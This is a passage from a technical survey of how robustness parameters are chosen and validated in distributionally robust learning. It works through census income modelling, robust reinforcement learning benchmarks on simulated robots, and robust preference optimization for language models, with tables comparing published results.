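When the curve is flat, modelers often decide in advance how to break ties, for instance by taking the most robust candidate whose score is within one standard error of the best. This makes the choice less dependent on chance but builds in an assumption. Here it would probably select a radius of 2 or 4, which helps if the first machine gets much worse and hurts if the second one fails. A rule that favored the smallest radius would build in the opposite assumption. It is more useful to look for a validation environment in which the candidates' scores differ. If none is available, the modeler should describe the chosen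 value as a judgment about the future, not as a result of tuning.

### When it makes sense to tune on the target

The Puerto Rican results seem to conflict with those from visual question answering, where tuning on the test set's reversed answers produced models that did worse on ordinary questions. In both cases researchers chose settings using data from the target. But Puerto Rico is a real place where someone might use the model, while the reversed answers were meant to represent shifts that nobody could foresee. A method tuned on those answers is no longer being tested on an unforeseen shift.

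Whether to tune on data from the target population therefore depends on the purpose. An agency that will use an income model in Puerto Rico should tune it on Puerto Rican records if it can get them. A researcher testing whether DRO protects a Californian model against unknown populations should not, because the result would then benefit from information that DRO is supposed to do without. That researcher could tune on a few other states and keep Puerto Rico for the final test. The gain from oracle validation shows that source data failed to identify the best available configuration, but not that the selected configuration would work elsewhere, such as in Hawaii.

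With Y|X-shifts, one model may be unable to serve both populations well. Suppose that among people with a certain job and level of schooling, 60% earn over $50,000 in California and 30% do in Puerto Rico. Predicting "over" for all of them is right for 60% in California and 30% in Puerto Rico, while predicting "under" is right for 40% and 70%. If the model has no other information about these people, no radius can give the better answer in both places. Tuning on Puerto Rican data selects "under", which raises accuracy there by 40 points but lowers it by 20 points if the agency uses the same model in California. To avoid that loss, the agency would need a separate model for each place, or a column such as English proficiency that accounts for the difference.

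## Evidence from simulated control tasks

In a simulator, researchers decide in advance what changes between environments, whereas with census data they could only work out afterwards what had changed between California and Puerto Rico. For example, they can weaken a simulated robot's motors by 20% or delay its actions by 8 milliseconds and keep everything else the same. This makes it easy to check whether they tested a robustness parameter on the same kind of shift they had used to choose it.

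### Robust reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. It learns a policy, which is a rule that picks an action in each situation. Researchers usually train policies in a simulator, because real robots are slow and can break, but no simulator matches the robot exactly. Robust reinforcement learning applies the idea of DRO to this mismatch. The uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ contains transition dynamics, which are the probabilities of what happens next after each action. Training looks for the policy π with the highest total reward under the worst dynamics in the set:

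$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Bigl[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r_t\Bigr].$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step *t*, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

*Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Panaganti and Kalathil, 2022) puts a ball around the simulator's probabilities for each combination of situation and action. An adversary picks the worst distribution in each ball separately, so even a small radius can have a large effect over a long task. Suppose a walking robot has a 0.1% chance of falling at each step in the simulator, so that it completes 100 steps about 90% of the time. If the adversary can add one percentage point to the chance of falling at every step, the robot completes them only 33% of the time.

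Panaganti and Kalathil bound the number of simulator samples needed to find a nearly optimal policy for a given radius. With total variation distance, this bound roughly quadruples when the number of states doubles, while the bound for ordinary training only doubles. But a simulator can produce as many samples as the computing budget allows, so sampling error is a smaller problem than with hospital or census records. The radius mainly has to cover the difference between the simulator and reality. Panaganti and Kalathil treat it as a design parameter, and their theory doesn't determine its value.

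### Early tests on one kind of change

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019) trained policies for nine simulated tasks. In one, a cart has to keep a pole balanced, and the uncertainty set contained just three versions of the simulator, each with a different pole length. During training, the robust agent acted only in the normal simulator. Whenever it updated its estimate of an action's value, it calculated what would have happened next in each of the three versions and used the lowest resulting value.

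Mankowitz and colleagues then tested the agents on three pole lengths that were not in the uncertainty set, and ran equivalent tests in the other tasks by changing other physical properties. The robust agents outperformed ordinary ones, even when the ordinary agents trained on many more samples, and more varied ones.

The spread of the three training values takes the place of a radius here. Mankowitz and colleagues chose the training and test values by hand. They describe this as common practice and point out that practitioners often know a system well enough to choose sensible values. They tried larger training sets, got similar results, and settled on three values to save computation.

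Panaganti and Kalathil searched over a radius on FrozenLake, a game in which an agent must cross a grid of ice without falling into holes. They tried values from 0.1 to 1.6 and preferred 1.2, based on the win rate in test environments where a random action replaced the agent's own 10% to 50% of the time. This is oracle validation, since they chose the radius using the same environments they tested on.

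The radius works more like a setting for caution, which one has to choose by looking at the results, than a measurement of the shift. None of the three distances that Panaganti and Kalathil analyze is close to the preferred radius of 1.2. In the standard version of the game, the agent slides in the direction it chose or to either side, with a chance of one third each, and never backwards. If half of its actions are random, it slides backwards an eighth of the time. Away from the edges, the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities is then 0.125. The Kullback–Leibler and chi-squared distances are both infinite, because sliding backwards was impossible before.

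Choosing and scoring a radius on one kind of change can still be informative. If no radius had helped against random actions, there would be little reason to expect help against anything else. Such tests can also show how far the protection extends, for example to poles longer than any in the training set. But they can't distinguish broad from narrow robustness. A policy that copes with random actions by taking a long detour around the holes will do well in all of these tests, but may still fail if a new hole opens on the detour.

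### Matching the radius to the noise

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on recorded data, without further access to the environment. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, first fit a world model, a simulator learned from the recorded data. Their uncertainty set contains every world model whose average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the fitted one is at most ε. As they train the policy, they keep changing the world model within this set to make the policy perform worse.

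The main tests added random noise to every movement of simulated robots, with a standard deviation of 5% of the movement. A joint that should turn 10 degrees would typically end up about half a degree off. Averaged over nine tasks, the proposed method scored 92.8 without noise and 93.4 with it. MOBILE, the ordinary method that scored best without noise, fell from 95.9 to 85.3. RAMBO, an earlier method that also trains against an adversarial world model, fell further, from 82.7 to 66.0, so training against an adversary does not guarantee a robust policy.

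Chen, Xu and colleagues also varied the radius from 1 to 50 and the noise from 0.05 to 0.2. The best radius grew with the noise, and they conclude that the radius should correlate with the size of the disturbance. This agrees with Li and colleagues' bound, in which the best radius equals the size of the shift.

A modeler who relied on their theory would instead choose the smallest set that contains the true dynamics. They prove a limit on how much worse the learned policy can be than the best one when the set meets this condition, and the limit gets looser as ε grows. Like the radii for sampling error discussed earlier, the set given by their formulas shrinks as recordings accumulate, with no allowance for noise that appears only after deployment.

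To use the experimental result, the modeler has to know roughly how noisy the deployed system will be. Engineers can sometimes find this out by measuring the noise in a robot's commands from its logs. The result also covers only one type of disturbance at several strengths, so it is no evidence that a radius suited to strong noise would suit a heavier robot or a slower camera.

### Many shifts in one benchmark

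*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) is a much broader comparison. Its library contains 17 robust methods and six standard ones, which were tested in 273 perturbation configurations, each a particular disturbance at a particular strength. The largest part of the benchmark compares 20 of the methods in 220 configurations, such as gravity at 60% to 140% of normal. A score of 0 usually represents random actions, and 100 a strong policy. Robust methods scored an average of 10.3 points higher than standard ones under the mildest shifts, but only 5.1 points higher under the most severe.

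Part of this advantage comes from the learning algorithms that the robust methods build on. Compared with their base algorithms, the two families of online methods, which learn by interacting with the simulator, gained 5.5 and 6.6 points. Of the three offline families, two gained 3.8 and 2.5 points and the third lost 0.1, though two of these three figures each come from a single method. This resembles the finding for tabular data that model class mattered more than the uncertainty set.

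A separate test looks at one source of shift at a time. It uses 22 settings for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and runs each of them for online and offline methods, which makes 44 configurations. They include noisy sensors, an adversary that opposes the robot's actions, weaker motors, pushes of 60 newtons and delays of up to 16 milliseconds. Among the online methods, two were the clear leaders:

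| Method | How it trains | Shift it targets | Shifts on which it led |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR-SAC | Varies the simulator's physical settings at random | Dynamics | Dynamics, delays in execution |
| ATLA-SA-PPO | Uses an adversary that falsifies the sensor readings | Observations | Observations, actions |

Both methods led on the shift they target, but each also led on one it was not designed for. Other methods with the same targets did not lead, and among offline methods the leader varied with the source of shift. Chen, Hu and colleagues conclude that the shift a method targets does not fully predict where it does best. The target is still a useful clue, since in the larger test the families that explicitly model changes in dynamics did best under such changes.

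For the three walking and running robots, DR-SAC draws gravity, body shape and motor strength from 90% to 110% of normal for each training episode. The larger test changes the same three quantities by up to 40%, so, like the test with pole lengths, it measures how far protection extends when the changes are in quantities that training already varied. DR-SAC's success with delays is more surprising than its success in the larger test, since its training contained no delays.

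Differences in training may also affect the ranking. Following its published configuration, ATLA-SA-PPO trained for about five million steps, while ordinary PPO, the algorithm it extends, trained for two million. The benchmark also tested each method at only one robustness setting per task. One offline method, for example, used a radius of 0.5 on Hopper and 0.3 on two other robots. A method that did badly on some shift might have done better with another radius, and these results don't show whether a radius tuned on sensor noise would also suit weaker motors.

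#### Several shifts at once

Real robots often face several changes together. Chen, Hu and colleagues took realistic ranges from two earlier robotics projects and applied them to Hopper and to a simulated arm that pushes an object. In the combined Hopper test, friction, weight and motor strength all differ from normal, the motors are noisy, something occasionally pushes the robot, and every action is delayed. The strongest online method, ATLA-SA-PPO, and the strongest offline method, RORL, both fell below half of their normal scores, and the combination lowered scores more than any single change did.

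Changes in dynamics lowered scores more than any other single shift in both tasks. On Hopper, delays alone removed about two-thirds of the score, so an interaction between the shifts doesn't seem necessary to explain the low combined score. The two tested methods were the strongest overall, but they were designed for observation shifts, so they weren't the obvious choice for a test dominated by changes in dynamics. A method such as DR-SAC might have lost less.

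#### Damage and the size of the shift

In another test, a two-armed robot works from camera images to insert a battery into a computer mouse. At the strongest level, the policy kept 95% of its normal performance under a change in gravity but only 33% under image blur. The blur changed the images by 13%, while a change in brightness altered them about seven times as much and did almost no harm. A radius based on how much the images change would be larger for the brightness change than for the more harmful blur, because it measures the size of a shift and ignores its direction.

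The choice of validation score also matters in these tasks, because success rate alone can hide differences in safety. When a robot arm had to open a drawer, a policy trained with random physical settings and one trained with SPiDR-PPO, a method that also limits unsafe behavior, both succeeded 99.6% of the time. But the SPiDR-PPO policy stayed within the allowed strain on the arm's joints in 84% of attempts, while the other policy never did.

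### Limiting claims to the conditions tested

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a rule for reporting such results. They divide each step of a control task into five components that can change:

- the state in which an episode starts
- how the agent observes the state
- how the hardware and software carry out the policy, for example after someone compresses the network
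- how the environment responds to an action
- how it assigns rewards

A change can happen between training and deployment, while the agent is still learning, or both. Wibowo and colleagues ask researchers to specify which component changes, when, how and, where possible, by how much. Researchers should limit any claim of robustness to the conditions they tested.

Wibowo and colleagues support the rule with published results for a simulated hand controlled from camera images. The table shows how much of its training performance each of two methods lost. The figures are approximate because the researchers read the training scores off published graphs.

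| Change | PIE-G, mild | PIE-G, strong | SGQN, mild | SGQN, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different colors | 24% | 30% | 30% | 64% |
| Moving background and lights | 23% | 35% | 26% | 64% |
| Different camera position | 17% | 81% | 18% | 43% |

PIE-G performs much better than the other method under a strong change of color, but much worse under a strong change of camera position. Under a mild change of camera position, the two perform about equally well, so a modeler who validated on that setting would have no reason to prefer either. A modeler who validated on color changes would choose PIE-G, which fails under a strong change of camera position.

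Wibowo and colleagues want researchers to name the particular change as well as the component that shifted, because two changes to the same component can have very different effects. In a driving simulator, a method called SVEA scored slightly higher in mildly different weather than in training, but lost 96% of its performance on unfamiliar road layouts. They classify both changes as shifts in the starting state.

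The cart experiment supports a claim about moderately different pole lengths, not about simulator errors in general. The FrozenLake result covers random actions at rates of 10% to 50%. When a parameter is tuned, it would make sense to report the validation shift in as much detail as the test shift, so that readers can see how much the two differ.

The rule is strict, since protection against one kind of shift sometimes carries over to another, as it did from physical settings to delays in RobustRLlib. But a modeler could not have relied on that before the test. The rule is also easier to follow in a simulator than in the field. When a real robot starts to fail, its operators often don't know which component has changed, and Wibowo and colleagues leave identifying it to future research.

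### Training for several uncertainty sets

In *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets*, Xie, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) train a single policy on many uncertainty sets, giving it the current set as an input, to avoid committing to one set before training. Each set has a center and a width for every uncertain quantity, such as a robot's weight or the friction in its joints. The user supplies a set when the policy starts work, and the policy should be cautious only about values in that set.

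Their full method, SIRSA, also narrows the set during use:

1. Several networks estimate the uncertain quantities from the robot's recent movements.
2. The average of their estimates becomes the new center, and their disagreement becomes the new width.
3. The policy acts to do well on average in the worst fraction α of environments in the new set.

Narrowing the set works only for quantities that the robot can measure in time. In one task, a robot arm has to put a peg into one of two boxes, and the nearer box accepts only small pegs. The arm can learn how strongly it responds to commands after a few movements, but it can't learn the peg's size without trying a box. It should therefore adapt to its own strength and stay cautious about the peg's size. In a simpler navigation task, a policy that estimated its environment did better than a robust policy when only the policy's speed was uncertain,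 but worse when the size of an obstacle was uncertain.

Xie and colleagues tested the policies on 20 new sets of environments in each of four tasks. They drew 50 environments from each set and recorded the lowest total reward. They ran two earlier robust methods, EPOpt and WCPG, both in their original form, with one set covering the whole training range, and in a new form trained on many sets.

| Task | EPOpt, one set | EPOpt, many sets | WCPG, one set | WCPG, many sets | SIRSA |
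|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 36.3 | 37.1 | 34.8 | 34.7 | 37.9 |
| Four-legged robot | 172 | 183 | 166 | 175 | 188 |
| Two-legged runner | 2,272 | 3,806 | 3,747 | 3,871 | 4,146 |
| Peg insertion | 43.2 | 70.6 | 33.8 | 68.3 | 83.4 |

Training on many sets helped a lot with the peg and in one of the two comparisons for the runner. The other differences are small, and several are within the margin of error. Some of the gain comes from extra information, because the policies trained on many sets were given a narrower set at test time, while the others had to prepare for the whole range. When Xie and colleagues gave every policy the whole range for the runner, EPOpt still scored higher when trained on many sets (3,360 compared with 1,516). WCPG scored lower (3,055 compared with 3,598), but that difference is within the margin of error. SIRSA scored 4,281.

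The modeler still has to choose a set, but can do so later and change it without retraining. In principle, validation would take much less computation, since one policy could be scored at many widths. The modeler also still has to choose the tail level α. Xie and colleagues ran the earlier methods at four values of α and reported the best result for each method, which amounts to using the test results to choose α. For SIRSA on the peg task, 0.5 worked best of the four values, and a smaller value made the policy too cautious.

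Another experiment tested a wrong set by placing the true values 25% to 100% further from the center than the set's edge. The versions of EPOpt and WCPG trained on many sets got worse faster than SIRSA, which could move its estimate outside the set it was given. A wrong set is therefore less harmful if the policy can correct it from experience.

However, the networks can estimate only the quantities they were trained to estimate. Training them requires the true values for every training environment, which are available in a simulator but usually not in hospital or census records. The test sets also varied the same quantities as the training sets. A runner trained on every combination of weight, friction and joint failure has no input for motor delay. If a delay occurs, the networks may estimate higher friction, and the policy would then adjust for friction rather than the delay.

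## Robustness parameters in training language models on human preferences

To train a language model on human preferences, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they use these comparisons to fit a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the language model directly to the comparisons, without a reward model. Both methods usually model the chance that a person prefers the first answer as 1/(1 + e^(−*m*)), which is 50% at *m* = 0 and 80% at *m* = 1.39. With a reward model, *m* is the first answer's score minus the second's. In DPO, *m* measures how much training has raised the language model's probability of giving the first answer relative to the second.

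Prompts, answers and preferences can all change between training and use. For example, a model trained on homework questions may get legal ones. The answers people compared often came from an older model, and the people who compared them may prefer shorter answers than the users do. Changes in prompts or answers are X-shifts, and a change in preferences is a Y|X-shift.

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* that robust training should concentrate on preferences. More data reduces uncertainty about prompts and answers, but people remain inconsistent however many comparisons they make, and developers often use AI judges that may not share human preferences. If they are right, a robustness radius for preferences shouldn't shrink to zero as the sample grows.

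### A bound on one preference probability

The method that Kim and colleagues propose, DPO-PRO, leaves the prompts and answers alone. For each comparison, it starts from the estimated probability *q* that people prefer the first answer, and lets an adversary replace it with any *p* that satisfies

$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\le\rho.$$

This is a chi-squared ball for a yes-or-no outcome, with radius ρ. The adversary can move the probability by at most $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$ and always moves it against the model's current preference. Unless *p* reaches 0 or 1, the robust loss is

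$$\text{DPO loss}+\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\;|m|.$$

The penalty is largest when people are divided but the model is confident. For example, if the model gives the first answer an 80% chance in two comparisons, the penalty is larger in the one where 60% of people prefer that answer than in the one where 90% do.

| People who prefer the first answer | Radius | Range open to the adversary | Loss of the 80% model | Model probability with the lowest robust loss |
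|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 90% | 0.362 | 90% |
| 90% | 0.008 | 87.3% to 92.7% | 0.399 | 87.3% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 80.5% to 99.5% | 0.493 | 80.5% |
| 60% | 0 | 60% | 0.778 | 60% |
| 60% | 0.008 | 55.6% to 64.4% | 0.838 | 55.6% |
| 60% | 0.1 | 44.5% to 75.5% | 0.992 | 50% |

At a radius of 0.1, the penalty is 0.13 for the clear comparison and 0.21 for the divided one. The last column shows the effect on training. The best model probability is always the value in the adversary's range closest to 50%. With the larger radius, the model still learns a fairly strong preference from the clear comparison but none from the divided one.

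The method needs an estimate of *q*. Developers can get one by asking several people or by querying an AI judge repeatedly. With a single vote, *q* is 0 or 1 and the adversary cannot change it, so DPO-PRO is the same as DPO. If developers want protection in that case too, Kim and colleagues suggest replacing 1 with a slightly smaller number.

### Tests with switched preferences

Kim and colleagues trained a small language model on UltraFeedback, a collection of 60,000 comparisons, and used a reward model to define the true preferences. They mixed these preferences with their opposites. When the opposites make up 30% of the mix, an answer truly preferred 90% of the time is preferred 66% of the time in the training data. When they make up 60%, that figure falls to 42%, so the wrong answer is preferred slightly more often.

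The table shows how often the reward model scored the trained model's answer above the preferred answer in the dataset.

| Method | No switching | 30% switching | 60% switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| DPO-PRO, radius 0.008 | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| DPO-PRO, radius 0.03 | 31.3% | 27.7% | 23.2% |
| DPO-PRO, radius 0.1 | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

The largest radius was the worst choice without switching and the best with 60% switching. At 30% switching, ordinary DPO beat DPO-PRO at all three radii, although the paper's text says DPO-PRO did better at every noise level. DrDPO, an earlier robust method that reweights whole comparisons, did best at that level, with 29.1%.

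The formula can explain these results. With 30% switching and a radius of 0.1, the adversary can move the apparent 66% to anywhere between 51% and 81%. The robust model learns 51%, which is further from the true 90% than the 66% that DPO learns. With 60% switching, the range is 26% to 58%, so the robust model learns no preference while DPO learns the wrong one. The radius would have to be about 0.95 for the set to contain the true preference. The much smaller radius helps because it keeps the model from learning from misleading data. It does not match the size of the shift, as it would if it were chosen using Li and colleagues' bound.

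The best radius also depends on the judge. When GPT-4o-mini compared the answers instead, a radius of 0.03 did slightly better than 0.1 at 60% switching, and no radius beat DPO at 0% switching.

In a second task, a language model wrote rules for deciding which mothers in an Indian health program should get calls from health workers. Kim and colleagues fixed the radius at 0.1 and didn't explain the choice. With no switching in the training data, DPO-PRO won 35.3% of comparisons and DPO won 55.0%. With 30% switching, DPO-PRO won 63.9% and DPO won 45.0%. Chance may account for much of the difference between these results, because DPO-PRO's own win rate nearly doubled when the training data got worse, which robustness can't easily explain. The results could also mean that the protection lowers performance when it isn't needed.

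### Reweighting whole comparisons

In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) mainly want to protect against new kinds of prompt. Their uncertainty set is a total variation ball around the training data. During training, the adversary reweights the comparisons in each small batch, and the radius is the share of the weight it can move. In a batch of ten, a radius of 0.2 lets it drop the two easiest comparisons and triple the weight of the hardest. At a radius of 1, only the hardest counts. As with any reweighting, the adversary can't add prompts that aren't in the data.

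Mandal and colleagues trained reward models on 400,000 comparisons and tested radii from 0.1 to 1 on RewardBench, a benchmark of chat, safety and reasoning tasks. Average accuracy was 72.3% for ordinary training, 72.9% at a radius of 0.2, 61.0% at 0.4 and 46.4% at 1. They call 0.2 optimal, but they base this on the same benchmark they use to report the improvement. The gain of 0.6 points over ordinary training is about as large as the standard errors, and it combines a rise of 4.6 points on reasoning with a fall of 2.5 on difficult chat questions.

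They used the same radii for DPO and got quite different results. The table gives scores on held-out data from the training collection and on two other benchmarks.

| Radius | Training collection | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (DPO) | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| 0.1 | 61.3 | 68.9 | 61.9 |
| 0.2 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 62.5 |
| 0.4 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| 0.6 | 63.8 | 69.3 | 64.1 |
| 0.8 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 |
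| 1.0 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

These figures show what would happen if a developer tuned on one column and deployed on another. Tuning on the training collection selects a radius of 1, which raises the MT-Bench score by 1.4 points but lowers the HHH-Alignment score by 4.7. Tuning on MT-Bench selects 0.4, which is slightly worse than ordinary DPO on HHH-Alignment. Tuning on HHH-Alignment selects 0.8, which also works well on MT-Bench. Some of these differences are uncertain, since the low score of 64.5 has a standard error of 2.6 points, but the benchmark used for tuning clearly affects whether the choice transfers.

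In the first column, robust training improved the score by up to 3.6 points on data like the training data, so at least part of its benefit does not come from protection against a shift. Gains on new benchmarks may therefore not come entirely from such protection.

### When the parameter is no longer a radius

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) puts a Wasserstein or Kullback–Leibler ball around the whole distribution of prompts, answers and preferences. Finding the exact worst case is too difficult when training a large language model, so the paper uses approximations that change what the robustness parameter means.

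The Wasserstein version, WDPO, adds a penalty, weighted by the radius, on how sharply the loss changes when the inputs change slightly. The theorem that justifies this approximation assumes that the radius shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, like a radius meant only to cover sampling error.

The Kullback–Leibler version, KLDPO, gives each comparison a weight proportional to $e^{\text{loss}/\tau}$. The robustness parameter τ is a temperature, and lower values give more robustness. If the losses on two comparisons differ by 0.1, the one with the higher loss gets 2.7 times the weight at τ = 0.1 and 7.4 times at τ = 0.05. Because the weights depend on how much the losses vary, a fixed temperature corresponds to different radii at different points in training.

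In one experiment, Xu and colleagues trained a small model to write text that scored high on a mixture of anger (weight 0.1) and fear (weight 0.9), then tested it as the weight on anger increased. DPO did best near the training mixture and got much worse further away, while both robust versions stayed fairly steady. This is a shift in one direction at several sizes, like the tests with different pole lengths in the cart experiment. A broader experiment used preferences based on pairs of qualities, such as truthfulness and complexity, and scored the models on five qualities, three of which were not used in training. Both robust versions beat DPO on all five. However, good answers tend to be good in several ways at once, so a quality that wasn't used in training isn't necessarily a very different preference.

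Changing the temperature τ had uneven effects on scores across tasks on a public leaderboard. On following instructions, a one-billion-parameter model scored 0.48 with DPO, 0.53 at τ = 0.1 and 0.56 at τ = 0.05. An eight-billion-parameter model scored 0.62 with DPO, 0.72 at τ = 0.005 and 0.75 at τ = 0.01. But the larger model's score on multi-step reasoning problems fell from 0.44 with DPO to 0.34 at τ = 0.005 and 0.36 at τ = 0.01.

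*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) applies similar sets to REBEL, a training method that predicts how much better one answer is than another, not just which is better. The sets cover prompts, answers and the observed difference in reward, and the paper uses chi-squared balls as well as the other two kinds.

Sahu and Wells repeated the emotion test and also trained models on one collection of prompts and tested them on HH-RLHF, a separate collection of human comparisons. A win meant that training had moved the model toward the answer people preferred. With the smaller model, DPO won 72.1% of the time and REBEL 73.8%. The robust versions of REBEL won 76.1% with a Wasserstein ball, 76.4% with a Kullback–Leibler ball and 77.3% with a chi-squared ball. The reported margins are ±1.2 to ±1.6 points, so adding robustness probably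 helped, but the ranking of the three robust versions is uncertain. Sahu and Wells don't give the radii or explain how they chose them in the main text or the appendix on training, so a developer who wanted to use the method would have to search for a radius from scratch.

### Separate radii for groups, prompts and preferences

*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) sets three separate limits on the adversary: how much weight it can move between groups of comparisons, how far it can move the numerical representation of a prompt, and what share of preference labels it can flip.

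The third budget works even when each comparison has only one vote. Ordinary DPO then keeps increasing *m* without limit, because more confidence in the recorded answer always lowers the loss. If the adversary can flip a share ρ of the labels, the loss gains a penalty of ρ*m* whenever *m* is positive, and the best value becomes

$$m^{*}=\ln\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}.$$

With a radius of ρ, the target for the model's probability is 1 − ρ. A radius of 0.05 gives a target of 95% confidence instead of 100%, and at 0.5 or above the model learns nothing from the comparison.

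Jian and Yang tested the method on four shifts they constructed: different shares of six groups, prompts with words replaced by synonyms, a different mixture of two reward functions, and all three changes combined. They also tried each budget separately. The table shows average accuracy for the smaller of their two base models.

| Protection | Group shift | Prompt shift | Preference shift | All three shifts |
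|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (DPO) | 81.8% | 83.2% | 82.9% | 82.6% |
| Groups only | 83.0% | 83.5% | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Prompts only | 82.8% | 84.7% | 85.0% | 84.4% |
| Preferences only | 82.8% | 84.3% | 83.3% | 83.2% |
| All three (TPO) | 84.6% | 85.5% | 85.4% | 85.3% |

This is the most direct evidence in these papers on whether protecting against one kind of shift helps under another. Under a preference shift, protecting against changes in prompts helped more than protecting against changes in preferences, and protecting only against changes in group shares did slightly worse than DPO. The table gives no margins of error, and many of the differences are only a point or two. Results also varied with the base model. Under the preference shift, WDPO beat DPO by 1.1 points on this model but trailed it by 1.6 on the other.

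The best label-flip radius also varied between models. On an instruction-following test, a three-billion-parameter model scored 63.5 at a radius of 0, 63.6 at 0.01 and 65.6 at 0.05. An eight-billion-parameter model scored 77.6 at 0, 79.6 at 0.005 and 77.5 at 0.01, so doubling the radius from 0.005 removed the gain.

### How the papers chose their parameters

The table compares the five papers. They are not a survey of all work on robust preference training.

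| Paper | Uncertainty set and parameter | How the value was chosen | Shift used for tuning | Shifts used for testing | Effect of changing the parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandal and colleagues | Total variation ball; share of weight moved between comparisons | All radii scored on the test benchmarks; 0.2 called optimal for reward models | The same benchmark as the test | New collections of prompts | Reward-model accuracy 72.9% at 0.2, 46.4% at 1 |
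| Xu and colleagues | Wasserstein or Kullback–Leibler ball; penalty weight or temperature | No rule in the main text | None named in the main text | New emotion mixtures, unseen qualities, other tasks | Instruction score 0.53 at τ = 0.1, 0.56 at τ = 0.05 |
| Kim and colleagues | Chi-squared ball for each preference probability | No rule stated; three values reported, then 0.1 fixed for the second task | None stated | Switched preferences | At 60% switching, 22.0% at 0.008 and 24.1% at 0.1; without it, 32.6% and 27.2% |
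| Sahu and Wells | Wasserstein, Kullback–Leibler or chi-squared ball; includes reward differences | No value or rule in the main text or training appendix | None stated there | New emotion mixtures, unseen qualities, a new collection of comparisons | Win rates given for one setting per method |
| Jian and Yang | Separate budgets for groups, prompts and flipped labels | Main text refers to an appendix | None named in the main text | Group, prompt, preference and combined shifts | Instruction score 79.6 at 0.005, 77.5 at 0.01 |

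None of the five main texts describes choosing a parameter on one kind of shift and testing it on another. Only the reward models of Mandal and colleagues have a clear basis for the choice, and they were tuned and tested on the same data. The other four main texts don't name a tuning shift to compare with the test shift, so their results can't count as successful transfers either.

The results show that robust training can help when preferences change, at least for some parameter values, but not that a developer could have found those values in advance.

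### Preferences that nobody sampled

Under these formulas, a larger radius also gives only limited help to people whose preferences the data don't include. Suppose 90% of the people sampled prefer the first answer, but only 30% of an unsampled group do. A model that has learned the 90% preference has an average loss of 1.64 for that group. DPO-PRO with a radius of 0.1 learns 80.5% instead, which lowers the loss to 1.21. A radius of about 1.8 would bring the model to 50% and the loss to 0.69. The lowest possible loss is 0.61, at a model probability of 30%, but no radius can bring the model that low. In a single comparison, DPO-PRO's radius and TPO's flipped labels can both make the model less sure of the sampled preference, but neither can make it adopt the opposite one.

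Being less sure still helps if the new group disagrees with the old one. But DPO-PRO offers less protection the more the sampled people agree, and none if they all agree. Reweighting has a similar gap, because if everyone in the sample preferred short answers, every reweighted version of the data would favor them too.

A more informative experiment would use people who disagree about different things. For example, researchers could choose the radius on comparisons from users who prefer longer answers, then test the model on comparisons from specialists who care mostly about factual errors.
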